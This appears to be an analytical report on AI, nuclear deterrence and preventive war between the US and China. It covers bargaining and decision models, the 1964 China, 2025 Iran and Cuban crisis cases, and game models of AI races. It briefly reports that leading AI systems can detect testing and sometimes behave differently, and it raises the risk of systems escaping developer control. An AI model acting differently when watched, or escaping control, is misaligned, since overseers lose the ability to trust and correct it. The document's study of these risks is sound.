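Hendrycks and colleagues mostly describe what might happen, and they do not predict which breakthrough would defeat the second strike. The possibilities they list are sensors that make the oceans transparent, the tracking of all mobile launchers, and a working missile shield. Their best argument is that superintelligence would speed up all military research. A rival that can counter one new weapon in ten years may not be able to counter ten in one year. They suggest that if only one country had superintelligence, it might overpower the others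 much as Spanish invaders overpowered the Aztecs. But China, unlike the Aztecs, can destroy its opponent's cities, so the comparison assumes that superintelligence would remove that ability, which Fearon thinks it could not do.

History gives them some support. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, argues that American intelligence had important successes in tracking submarines and mobile missiles during and after the Cold War, and that second-strike forces have been far more vulnerable than most analysts admit. Winter-Levy accepts that the US Navy was good at following Soviet submarines for a time, partly because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. In his view, this never came close to making a splendid first strike possible. But the Soviet experience does show that a nuclear power can be slow to protect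 itself even when its survival is at stake.

In an MIT dissertation on AI and the US-China balance of power, Chang (2021) simulated a nuclear war between the two countries. He measured how much land the United States would have to destroy with nuclear weapons to eliminate China's mobile launchers. Better tracking with deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, reduced this area by a factor of 10 to 100. If the number of warheads needed fell in proportion, a task that had required 1,000 would require 10 to 100. The simulated strike succeeded when Chinese forces were at low or medium alert.

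This is the strongest evidence that AI could threaten China's deterrent without superintelligence. But it covers only land-based platforms, and Chang says China has countermeasures available. The result also depends on surprise. American leaders would be most tempted to consider such a strike during a crisis, when China would probably have raised its alert level and dispersed its launchers. Chang predicts greater nuclear tension, which could follow even if nobody attempted a strike.

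In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that cost has protected the second strike more than physics has. In his example, a new missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so one side can always build more missiles than the other can afford to intercept. He thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford huge satellite networks and missile defences, while its rival's costs stayed the same.

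A tenfold saving would only make the interceptor as cheap as the missile, though a richer state could still win an exchange at equal cost by outspending its rival. Pimpale's example of a reversal, with interceptors at $100,000, requires a hundredfold saving. His evidence for lower costs includes the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend about half and about two-thirds of their money on research and administration. If AI did all of that work at no cost, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from manufacturing and parts. Pimpale expects parts to become much cheaper too, because research and testing can account for far more of a component's price than its materials do. His forecast is possible, but it depends on savings throughout the supply chain.

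Pimpale's projects would also be visible to a rival, which would see thousands of interceptors going into orbit and have years to respond. Winter-Levy is more concerned about a sudden improvement in how the United States analyses intelligence it already collects, because China might not know about it. The danger then depends on whether AI improves faster than the other state adapts. He thinks testing, military bureaucracy and political caution would slow the use of AI even if it went from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months.

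Nuclear experts also disagree about whether a strike has to be perfect to be useful. Many academics think that if a tenth of an arsenal gets through, nobody has won in any meaningful sense. But American policy has long included *damage limitation*, which means threatening an enemy's nuclear forces so that fewer weapons would hit the United States. Its supporters think losing two cities is far better than losing twenty. If they are right, AI could give the United States more bargaining power long before it made a perfect first strike possible.

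### Where the two countries stand in late 2026

The United States is ahead of China in AI, and its lead is largest in computing power. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images and public documents to study a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres. They estimate that it has roughly 7 per cent of the computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028. The research group Epoch AI, in its data centre directory entry *Huawei Horinger* (2026), puts the site's capacity at the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. These figures imply that Colossus 2 has the equivalent of more than a million.

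Chip production is a better guide to each country's total computing power than a comparison of two sites. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about 25 times less computing power than Nvidia, and think it unlikely to catch up by 2030. Huawei's supply of high-bandwidth memory, which advanced AI chips need, should improve. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, but its advantage in computing power per gigabyte to grow from nearly 3 times to 9. Together these changes would only roughly halve the gap.

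China trails the United States by much less in AI models than in chips. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, puts the American lead in models at three to six months and expects it to grow to nine. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives nine months as the upper figure. Parekh explains that Chinese companies kept up by using smuggled Nvidia chips, renting other chips in nearby countries, and training their models on the outputs of American models. In November 2026 Washington and the American laboratories moved to block all three practices. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, describe an important Chinese advantage, an enormous expansion of the country's electricity supply that could help it narrow the gap.

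A nine-month lead means little if military power still takes years to build, since China could have similar models before the United States had built the new weapons. The lead would matter much more if the leading model could take over AI research and widen the lead by itself. Computing power would then probably matter more than the present gap between models, because it would limit how many copies of its model each side could run as researchers.

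For conventional weapons, Chang concluded in 2021 that if AI-enabled autonomous weapons proved decisive, control over advanced chips would almost certainly let the United States make better use of them than China for at least ten years. He also found that if China tried to divert chips from civilian uses or rely on older ones, it would probably fail for technical reasons. The production estimates for 2030 are consistent with that judgement so far.

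Recent progress in cyber operations is harder to translate into military power. Pimpale cites Anthropic's Mythos model, which can find software flaws. He doubts that AI could simply take over a system that warns of nuclear attack, but suggests that an attacker could use such flaws to confuse or delay the warning. Defenders can also find flaws and fix them. Winter-Levy adds that an attacker could not safely test malware on a real command network, because the test might look like the start of a nuclear attack. Skill at finding flaws in ordinary software is therefore not evidence that anyone can break into such a network.

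### Coercion below the nuclear threshold

Fearon does not claim that nuclear weapons make a lead in AI irrelevant. He compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A state that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, so the outcome depends at least as much on which side cares more as on which is stronger. Being able to raise the bid protects a country's survival very well, but gives much less protection to things it would not risk destruction to keep.

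With what Hendrycks and colleagues call "subnuclear dominance", an American government with far better drones and cyberweapons might win a naval clash or disrupt the Chinese economy while leaving China's nuclear forces alone. Fearon accepts that early users of AI could seize or hold territory that is not vital to a nuclear rival, much as drones helped Azerbaijan to take Nagorno-Karabakh. He also accepts that conventional operations would become much more powerful, at least for a while, if one side could remove every cyber intrusion from its own systems and disable the other's communications. Once both sides have AGI, he expects the defence to benefit more, because attacking forces have to cross open ground where better sensors and weapons can find and hit them.

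Winter-Levy doubts that such an advantage would achieve much. States have a very mixed record of using sanctions, cyberattacks and propaganda to coerce nuclear powers, and technological superiority did not bring the United States victory over the Taliban. These examples are most convincing where the weaker side cared more about the outcome, and less reassuring about disputes over export rules or uninhabited reefs, where neither side may care enough to raise the risk very far.

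### What the dispute implies for p₂ and c

In Fearon's model, p₂ is the rising state's chance of winning a war after the shift, and c is the harm a war does to the declining state. If he is right about nuclear weapons, AI would hardly change any country's chance of conquering a nuclear rival, and c would stay enormous. In the worked example, the declining state fights only if c is below 5, half the present value of everything in dispute. A nuclear war would do China far more harm than that, so starting one to prevent an American lead would be irrational.

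Taken literally, the model also implies that a state facing such large losses from war would give up everything rather than fight. North Korea does not behave that way, because it can choose to run a risk of war, which the model does not allow. Suppose that a state would lose 100 in a nuclear war and 9 by giving in. It would do better to resist if this carried less than a 9 per cent risk of war and otherwise made its rival back down. While the second strike survives, the threat to run such a risk limits what the leader can take. Damage limitation would weaken that threat by reducing the leader's losses in a nuclear war.

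If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, p₂ could rise to 1, but another change would matter more. The model treats losing everything in dispute as the worst that peace can bring, and gives it a value of zero. Under a strategic monopoly, a state might also lose its independence or its existence. Let L be that extra loss, starting next year. With the other numbers unchanged, the declining state fights if

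6 − c > 1 − 0.9L

which means that it fights if c is less than 5 + 0.9L. If L is 20, it would accept a war costing up to 23. But if a nuclear war now and the loss of its existence later would each cost 100, it would still do better to wait, since the threshold would be 95. Even a believable threat to China's survival would therefore not necessarily justify an open attack on a United States whose nuclear weapons still worked. It would give China a much stronger reason to try something cheaper, such as sabotage.

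In smaller disputes, the commitment problem could arise even if Fearon is entirely right about nuclear weapons. In his model, if war costs the declining state only as much as one year of the disputed good, a jump of six percentage points in the rising state's chance of winning is enough to make the declining state attack. A lead in AI could plausibly produce a jump of that size in a naval or cyber conflict. But the cost stays that low only if the conflict stays limited. If a nuclear war would cost 1,000 times as much as a year of the disputed good, even a 1 per cent chance of escalation adds 10 to the expected cost of war, c, which is enough to make the declining state prefer peace.

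## Striking or waiting when AI's effects are uncertain

A government worried about a rival's lead in AI may have to act before specialists agree on whether AI can defeat a nuclear deterrent. Fearon's model of preventive war leaves out this difficulty, because both states in it know how far power will shift. If the United States were pulling ahead, China's leaders would not know how far power would shift, so attacking American AI projects might save their country or might start a terrible war over a threat that would never have arisen.

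### How sure a state must be before it attacks

Disaster requires that AI can give a country a decisive advantage, that the rival obtains this advantage, and that the rival then uses it against the threatened state. The overall probability of disaster, q, is the product of the probabilities of these three events, each estimated assuming the earlier ones have happened. Let V be the loss from disaster, c the loss from launching a preventive attack, and s the probability that the attack works.

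If the threatened state never attacks, its expected loss is qV. If it attacks, it pays c whatever happens, and it still loses V if the danger was real and the attack failed, so its expected loss is c + (1 − s)qV. Attacking is better than never attacking when

s·q·V > c

Nobody has measured these quantities, so the values here are illustrative. A doubtful government might put the chance that a decisive advantage is possible at 0.3, the chance that its rival would get it at 0.6, and the chance that the rival would use it at 0.3, which gives a q of 0.054. An alarmed government might put the same chances at 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7, which gives a q of 0.504. If an attack has an even chance of working, the doubtful government should attack only if V is more than about 37 times c, and the alarmed one only if V is more than about 4 times c. Their estimates differ by less than a factor of three on each question,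 but their thresholds differ by a factor of about nine.

Between nuclear powers, most of c is the risk that the attack leads to nuclear war. If falling under a rival's domination would be exactly as bad as a nuclear war, and we ignore all the smaller costs, the state should attack only if s times q, the chance that the attack averts domination, is greater than the chance that it starts a nuclear war. The chance of averting domination is about 25 per cent for the alarmed government and 2.7 per cent for the doubtful one. A risk of nuclear war below 2.7 per cent is hard to believe for a missile strike on American data centres, but more plausible for a cyberattack that nobody could trace.

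Patell and Guest derive a similar threshold for a state that is certain both that its rival will obtain a decisive advantage and that an attack would work. That state should attack if the chance of the rival turning aggressive exceeds c/V. If V is 12 times c, the threshold is about 8 per cent, so the state attacks even when it is 90 per cent sure that the rival will behave well. If the state instead shares the doubtful government's views about the technology and gives an attack only an even chance of success, it attacks only when it is more than 93 per cent sure that the rival would use its advantage. A state that doubts the technology therefore needs much less trust in its rival's intentions to hold back, which is why Patell and Guest think American reassurance could work under realistic conditions, though it would probably fail under the hardest ones.

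The formula may also leave out steps between a rival's success and disaster. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes's report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that a country that built AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, military power or influence, and that this conversion could sometimes be unworkable. A government that gave the conversion an even chance of succeeding would halve its q, which would raise the doubtful government's threshold from 37 to 74.

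### When it pays to wait

A state can wait, find out more, and attack only if the danger turns out to be real, rather than attacking now or ruling out an attack. But a later attack may be less likely to work, because the rival will have had time to protect its data centres or copy its models elsewhere.

Suppose that the state will learn the truth before its last opportunity to attack, and that an attack at that point would work with probability s₂. If there is no danger, waiting costs nothing. If there is, the state pays for the later attack and still loses V if it fails, so the expected loss from waiting is q(c + (1 − s₂)V). Comparing this with an attack now, waiting is better when

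c(1 − q) > q·V·(s − s₂)

The left side is the benefit of not attacking over a false alarm, and the right side is the loss from attacking later, when success is less likely.

Suppose q is 0.2, V is 12c, s is 0.5 and s₂ is 0.3. The left side is 0.8c and the right side is 0.48c, so the state should wait. Its expected loss is 2.4c if it never attacks, 2.2c if it attacks now and 1.88c if it waits. A government that compared only attacking now with never attacking would correctly conclude that attacking was better, but the war it started would be unnecessary four times out of five.

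The result depends on how quickly the opportunity disappears. An attack now costs 2.2c in every row of this table.

| Chance that a later attack would work | Expected loss from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.40c | Wait |
| 30% | 1.88c | Wait |
| 10% | 2.36c | Attack now |
| 0% | 2.40c | Attack now |

With these values, the choice between striking and waiting changes if the later chance falls below about 17 per cent, or if it stays at 30 per cent but q rises above about 29 per cent.

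The weakest assumption is that the state will learn the truth in time. If it would do nothing without learning the truth, waiting is still better than attacking now as long as the chance of learning it in time is above about 38 per cent. The real chance may be lower. CNAS divides the arrival of AGI into phases (both countries pursue it, one is on the cusp, one has it, both have it) but warns that the phases could blur together if AGI emerges gradually or out of sight. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, that tests of what it can do are often inaccurate, and that leading systems can frequently tell when someone is testing them and sometimes behave differently. A laboratory may therefore be uncertain what its own model can do, and a foreign intelligence service is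 unlikely to know more.

Waiting postpones the risk of war until the evidence becomes clear. The doubtful government, with V at 12c, would never attack on its present beliefs, but if it learned that the danger was real, even a 30 per cent chance of success would be worth taking. Rendall and colleagues think a state would be especially likely to risk nuclear war if it could see that a rival's leading AI systems were rapidly improving themselves in an "intelligence explosion".

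A state can also spend money on reducing the danger. Under the strategy that Frelinger and Mueller call AGI Rideout, the United States would make its AI industry and infrastructure more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled forces, whatever course the technology takes. Suppose that preparations costing 0.3c would reduce V from 12c to 9c. Including that expense, the loss would be 2.1c from never attacking and 1.76c from waiting, so attacking now would become the worst choice. Such preparations have the great advantage of being useful before anyone knows AI's true effects. It is much less clear whether any preparation could reduce the loss much if a rival really had a decisive advantage.

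### Investment that a rival cannot see

In Fearon's model, power shifts by itself, as it might through faster economic growth. But states often gain power by choosing to invest in weapons, and a rival can threaten to attack if they do. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro showed in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that this makes a large difference.

If the rival can see the investment as soon as it begins, there is no war. If the new weapons would shift power so far that the rival would rather fight than let the investor finish them, the investor knows this and doesn't start. If the shift would be too small to be worth a war, the investor goes ahead and the rival tolerates it.

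War becomes possible when a state's investment in weaponising AI is hidden. That state may hope to finish in secret, before its rival can stop it. Because the rival knows this, it may attack on suspicion, even if the state it suspects is not weaponising AI.

A much simplified version shows how often such an attack would hit the wrong target. Suppose that a state's secret programme, if not stopped, would do its rival 12 times as much harm as the rival would suffer by attacking, and that an attack has an even chance of stopping the programme. Attacking is then worthwhile if the chance that a programme exists is more than one in six. Neither side can settle on a predictable policy, because the state would certainly build if the rival never attacked, and building would not be worthwhile if the rival always attacked. In equilibrium the state builds with a probability of one in six, which leaves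 the rival indifferent between attacking and waiting. The rival sometimes attacks, and five out of six of its attacks hit a state with no programme.

Better weapons make mistaken attacks more likely. If an attack always worked, the rival would be indifferent between striking and waiting when the chance that the target had a programme was one in twelve. At that chance, eleven out of twelve attacks would hit a state with no programme. Debs and Monteiro reached the same conclusion in their full model. Their main case is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the United States launched without conclusive evidence of an Iraqi weapons programme. It found no active programme afterwards.

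AI combines the two kinds of power shift. Satellites can find a large data centre, but a threat to bomb it unless construction stopped would rarely be believable, because data centres have many ordinary commercial uses. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. The visible growth of AI is therefore more like the economic growth in Fearon's model, which a rival can see but cannot deter.

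The work done inside data centres is hidden. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, notes in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues that a country may run a data centre on another country's territory, that outsiders find it hard to check what chips are doing, and that better algorithms let a developer do more with the same chips. A secret military project could use any of these. The reasoning about suspicion therefore applies even between two countries that photograph each other's data centres every day, and most strongly if one of them thinks that a new algorithm, rather than many more chips, could produce a sudden jump.

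### Who is more likely to attack

In Burdette and Demelash's framework, the pressure to attack depends on four variables: the expected shift in power, how well the available means of prevention would work, what they would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The first three correspond roughly to qV, s and c. The fourth changes c. If leaders think the same war has an even chance of happening anyway, starting it now adds only half its cost, and the doubtful government's threshold falls from 37 to about 19.

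This makes a crisis over Taiwan particularly dangerous. A Chinese or American government that would never start a war over data centres might add them to its targets once it believed war was coming. Rendall and colleagues also expect an AI race to make such a crisis more likely to turn into war.

Burdette and Demelash analysed three scenarios for preventive action. In their working paper, they judged war unlikely, and a preventive war more likely to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. In the final version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, they still judge war unlikely, but they make the same comparison for preventive attacks, which can include strikes too limited to amount to a war.

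The low overall estimate makes sense because leaders would have to believe several things before they attacked. According to a passage quoted in Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and especially if they also think that change will be rapid and that the first country to adopt AGI will keep its lead. Even then, they would need a method of attack that they expected to work, with consequences they could accept. The estimate is a judgement based on scenarios, though, and there are no past AGI races to check it against.

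Under the formula, a leader with a monopoly might be readier to attack because it no longer has to guess what AGI can do, and its AI may help it find targets and defend itself against retaliation. Suppose the leader puts the chance that AGI can give a decisive advantage at 0.9, the chance that its rival will catch up and gain one at 0.8, and the chance that the rival would use it at 0.5. If an attack would work 70 per cent of the time, the leader attacks when V is more than 4 times c. This is the same threshold as the alarmed government's, although the leader trusts its rival more. But the leader may have less to lose, because if its rival caught up, the two might deter each other, whereas a country that failed to prevent a monopoly could find itself at the monopolist's mercy.

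### Whether speed or ambiguity is the greater danger

If waiting is worthwhile only when states learn AI's effects in time, the length of the uncertain period matters. In the 2025 collection, Sarah Kreps thinks the danger lies in a long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives, while Brundage thinks it lies in the speed of the race.

Kreps calls the ambiguous period the "pre-AGI zone". During this period, states don't know what their rivals can do, what they intend, or what would provoke them, so they assume the worst. Kreps compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Passing through the zone quickly would leave less time for such mistakes, provided governments could follow one another's progress through indicators such as published test results and the size of training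 runs. AGI might then help keep the peace by simulating how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions.

Brundage replies in effect that there will be no time to learn. The Cold War became fairly stable only after years of diplomacy, military contacts and thinking about deterrence, whereas AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months. A state that thought its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent might feel compelled to attack on incomplete information. (Brundage calls this pre-emptive war, but in the terms used here it is preventive.)

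They also expect different timetables. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Rendall and colleagues report that many experts now expect AGI within a decade and that a few think it has already arrived. Governments may therefore not face the long period of ambiguity that Kreps assumes.

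Faster AI progress reduces the total risk of an attack based on a misjudgement only if the annual risk does not rise too much. If the annual risk is 1 per cent, the risk over 20 years is about 18 per cent. If the same progress took five years and the annual risk stayed the same, the total would fall to about 5 per cent. But if the annual risk rose to 4 per cent, because governments had to interpret more changes with less time for each, the total would again be about 18 per cent.

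Kreps proposes combining speed with transparency, and the case for speed depends on that transparency. Kreps admits that a state that reveals its progress while its rival hides could put itself at a disadvantage. The editors of the collection also ask whether competitive pressure would make openness less likely, as it already tends to do among companies. If it did, the race could be both fast and secret, which would combine what the two contributors fear.

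Even perfect transparency would address only the information problem. It would stop China from attacking over a false alarm, but if an American lead really was about to become decisive, transparency would confirm China's reason to attack, and a fast race would leave little time for concessions. Kreps is therefore most persuasive if no decisive lead is close; otherwise, Brundage's concern about speed is more serious.

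### Leaders who do not believe in superintelligence

A government that thinks superintelligence is impossible sets q at zero and will not attack, whatever the value of V. Rendall and colleagues see this as one reason to doubt that a preventive war will happen, because superintelligence is still theoretical and policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. They warn that the same complacency could lead governments to underestimate the danger of losing control of the technology.

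Doubt that AI will bring a decisive strategic advantage may be more common in Beijing than in Washington. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for the Chinese government but does not guide China's AI community as it guides Silicon Valley, and perhaps never will. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's declaration "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Chinese officials may read this slogan as a sign that he expects such an advantage, although it is not evidence that he does.

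This protection could disappear quickly. With V at 12c and an even chance of success, the alarmed government should attack and the doubtful government should not. A convincing demonstration or a single intelligence report might turn a doubtful government into an alarmed one. If that government had never taken the subject seriously, it would then be deciding late, with poor information about its targets and without having discussed any alternative with its rival.

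Import AI describes the resulting dilemma for government advisers. If they convince leaders that AI will be immensely powerful, they may also give them a reason to attack. If they say little, they have to hope that AI will create stability when it arrives. Keeping leaders ignorant is a poor way to prevent war, because advisers in one country cannot control what leaders in the other believe, and ignorant leaders have no reason to negotiate either. Advisers would do better to explain both the danger and the uncertainty. In the example with a q of 0.2, a leader who understands both should wait.

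Some preparation for these decisions has begun. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises at the research organisation RAND in which participants confront an AI crisis, guided by a simulated national security adviser. CNAS recommends an exercise on a narrower question, when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and Stokes thinks the options examined should include military strikes on Chinese data centres. Such an exercise might show officials how serious the consequences of a strike would be. It could also make Chinese leaders think an attack was more likely, giving them more reason to act first.

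### China in 1964 and Iran in 2025

The United States has faced this kind of decision about China before. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, used declassified records to show that American leaders seriously considered attacking China's nuclear programme. President Kennedy was particularly alarmed. In July 1963 he told his negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would act against the programme or accept American action, but Khrushchev was not interested.

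By 1964 the argument for waiting was stronger, mainly because officials had reconsidered how much a Chinese bomb would matter. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, concluded that China's force would be small and vulnerable, and that its leaders would be unlikely to risk American retaliation by using it. In terms of the formula, China was almost certain to get the weapon but unlikely to gain much from it. Johnson also thought an attack would disable the known facilities for perhaps four or five years at best, and officials were not sure they had found all of them.

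In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers recommended letting China's first nuclear test go ahead rather than attacking without provocation. They added that if the United States were already fighting China for another reason, it should look closely at striking the nuclear sites. This is how Burdette and Demelash's fourth variable would work, with an attack becoming more attractive once war is unavoidable. China tested the bomb on 16 October, and President Nixon visited Beijing less than eight years later.

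Waiting turned out well, even though an official estimate in August had wrongly judged that China would probably not test a bomb before the end of the year. The mistake did little harm because the American arsenal was enormous and a first Chinese test did not threaten it. A country that was equally mistaken about a rival's superintelligence might not get another chance to respond.

In June 2025 Israel and the United States chose to strike Iran rather than wait. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear and military sites on 13 June, and American aircraft and missiles struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade, but American intelligence agencies had told Congress in March that they judged Iran was not building a bomb. The attack fits Debs and Monteiro's account fairly well, because inspectors could see much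 of the enrichment but nobody outside Iran could be sure whether it would secretly take the remaining steps to a bomb.

Israel and the United States could also expect to suffer less harm than in a war between great powers. Iran had no nuclear weapons, and earlier fighting had weakened its air defences and its allies. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel, but it responded directly to the American strikes by attacking a base in Qatar after giving advance warning, and that attack killed nobody.

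The attack's success is much harder to judge. An early American military assessment estimated that it had delayed Iran's programme by a few months, and the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. Iran then suspended its cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer verify where the enriched uranium was. An attack can therefore make the next decision harder by leaving the attacker with less information. By March 2026 Iran and the United States were in conflict again, and Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

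The two decisions are broadly consistent with the formula. American leaders held back when they thought the danger was limited and war with China would be very costly, and attacked when they thought the danger was serious and Iran could do them little harm. But historians can fit almost any decision to a formula with four unknowns. Both cases also differ from an attack on American or Chinese AI in the most important respect, because China in 1964 and Iran in 2025 had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

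The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is closer in that respect, and Rendall and colleagues cite it as evidence that a state may risk nuclear war to avoid a large strategic loss. The Soviet Union had tried to secretly install missiles in Cuba, and American reconnaissance aircraft found them before all were ready. Kennedy considered an immediate air strike but chose a naval blockade, which left time to negotiate. The Soviet Union withdrew the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret assurance that American missiles would leave Turkey. Kennedy could wait because photographs showed what the Soviet Union was building and roughly when it would be ready, but photographs of a data centre could not give a president the same information about the AI model inside.

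## Racing or holding back in the game models

A government that decides not to attack a rival's AI projects still has to choose how fast to pursue its own. It can race, which here means putting speed ahead of safety work, or hold back until its developers understand their systems better. Part of the danger is that a system could escape its developers' control and harm both countries, whichever of them built it.

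### One game with two answers

Suppose the United States and China each choose once whether to race or hold back, without knowing the other's choice. If both hold back, each gets 0. A country that races alone gains a lead worth W, but racing creates a probability y of a disaster in which each country would lose L, so its expected payoff is W − yL. The country left behind bears the same risk and also loses D, the harm of facing a stronger rival, so its expected payoff is −D − yL. If both race, neither gains a lead, the probability of disaster rises to x, and each has an expected payoff of −xL.

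The table uses W = 5, L = 20 and D = 6, with two views of the risk. Each entry is the expected payoff to the country making the choice.

| Its choice | Rival's choice | Lower risk (y = 0.1, x = 0.2) | Higher risk (y = 0.4, x = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Hold back | 0 | 0 |
| Race | Hold back | 3 | −3 |
| Hold back | Race | −8 | −14 |
| Race | Race | −4 | −10 |

With the lower risk, racing is better whatever the rival does. Both countries therefore race and get −4, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if both held back. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. It is a simple commitment problem, because each country would have reason to break a promise to hold back even if it were certain that the other would keep its own.

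With the higher risk, a country that races alone loses 3, so it will hold back if it expects its rival to do so. If it expects its rival to race, it will race too, because it would lose 10 by racing and 14 by holding back. This is an *assurance game*, with two stable outcomes in which both countries hold back or both race. A promise to hold back can now be credible, because each country benefits from keeping its promise as long as the other does too. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it is more than about 57 per cent sure that its rival will.

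Two conditions decide which game the countries are in. If yL is greater than W, a country does best to hold back when its rival holds back. Unless (x − y)L is greater than D, it does best to race when its rival races. A country facing a racing rival already bears most of the danger, so only the extra danger from joining the race can deter it. Much of the disagreement between the published models comes from this difference between the danger of starting a race and the extra danger of joining one.

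### When governments disagree about the danger

Only the two probabilities in the table changed, and nobody knows their true values. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which between 38 and 51 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe such as permanent loss of human control. If y is 0.1, both countries can stably hold back only if each would lose more than ten times as much from a disaster as it would gain from a lead. A government could easily believe this if it imagines human extinction, but might not if it imagines a very bad industrial accident.

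If Washington believes in the lower risk and Beijing in the higher one, Washington will race whatever Beijing does. Beijing knows this, so it races too, although it would have held back if Washington had. The result is the same if their beliefs are reversed.

Two worried governments can also end up racing if neither knows that the other is worried. Suppose each believes in the higher risk but sees an even chance that its rival does, and an unworried rival would certainly race. Holding back is then worth −7 at best, while racing is worth −6.5, so both race.

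The governments could not convince each other just by saying that they are worried, because an unworried government would say the same to make its rival hold back, which would raise its own payoff from −4 to 3.

Roussel and colleagues think governments' fear of losing control is growing. Their evidence includes President Biden's executive order on AI safety in October 2023 and the government safety institutes created in the following months. This evidence is out of date for Washington, because President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and published an action plan called *Winning the Race* that July. Polls show much of the American public is worried, but they do not choose the pace of development.

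### The RAND models and the value of repetition

The modelling of AI races largely began with *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can improve its chances by skimping on safety. Disaster becomes more likely with more teams or more hostility between them, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. Surprisingly, information can also increase the danger. A team that knows it is slightly behind can tell that skimping a little more on safety could put it in front, whereas a team that cannot see its rivals has less reason to think so.

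Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, study the choice between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. Exactly one of two countries will build AGI. The first to do so receives A and the other a smaller amount, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first, but a country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has only a chance u. If either country accelerates, both pay an expected cost R for the added danger. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

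(0.5 − u)(A − B) > R

and an assurance game if the left side is smaller. If being first is worth 100, being second is worth 40 and u is 0.2, then accelerating alone raises a country's expected payoff by 18, before it counts the danger. The two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if R is below 18.

In the model, a second accelerating country adds no danger, which is the same as setting x equal to y in the small game. Accelerating is therefore always the best response to a rival that accelerates, however large R is. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a second racer might add to the risk.

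That change could produce a third kind of game. If y is 0.1 but x is 0.5 in the small game, a country left behind loses 8, but it would lose 10 if it joined the race. A country that races alone still gains 3. Each country then wants to do the opposite of its rival, as in the game of chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. In this game a government would gain by committing to race, for instance by signing data-centre contracts it could not cancel, because its rival would then do better to give way. Abraham and colleagues consider chicken unrealistic for AGI, but in their model the danger does not grow when the second country joins the race.

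Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives and the game ends. They examine a strategy in which both countries keep to the baseline until one accelerates, after which both accelerate permanently.

With the same numbers and R at 9, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if the countries choose only once. A country that breaks the agreement gains its advantage of 18 only if AGI arrives before its rival responds. It loses 9 in any case, because both countries will then race until AGI arrives. If we ignore their income before AGI, the agreement holds as long as the chance of AGI arriving before the rival responds is below one half. If AGI had a 20 per cent chance of arriving each year, the chance of it arriving within three years would be 49 per cent, and within four years 59 per cent. The countries would therefore need to detect cheating within about three years,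 and much sooner if they thought AGI was close.

Income earned before AGI arrives can also help countries hold back. If steady development earns more than a race does, perhaps because companies put more effort into useful products, a country that starts a race gives up that extra income every year until AGI arrives. This loss matters most when AGI is far away, so an agreement would probably be easiest to keep in the early years and hardest when AGI seemed imminent.

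Repetition has the opposite effect in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND. Root begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, played once. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, so both choose sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might make possible, repeated play, and pre-emptive strikes, and finds that each makes the competition more unstable. Conditions for cooperation appear only when the model includes accumulating risks from misuse, misaligned AI or the spread of dangerous technology.

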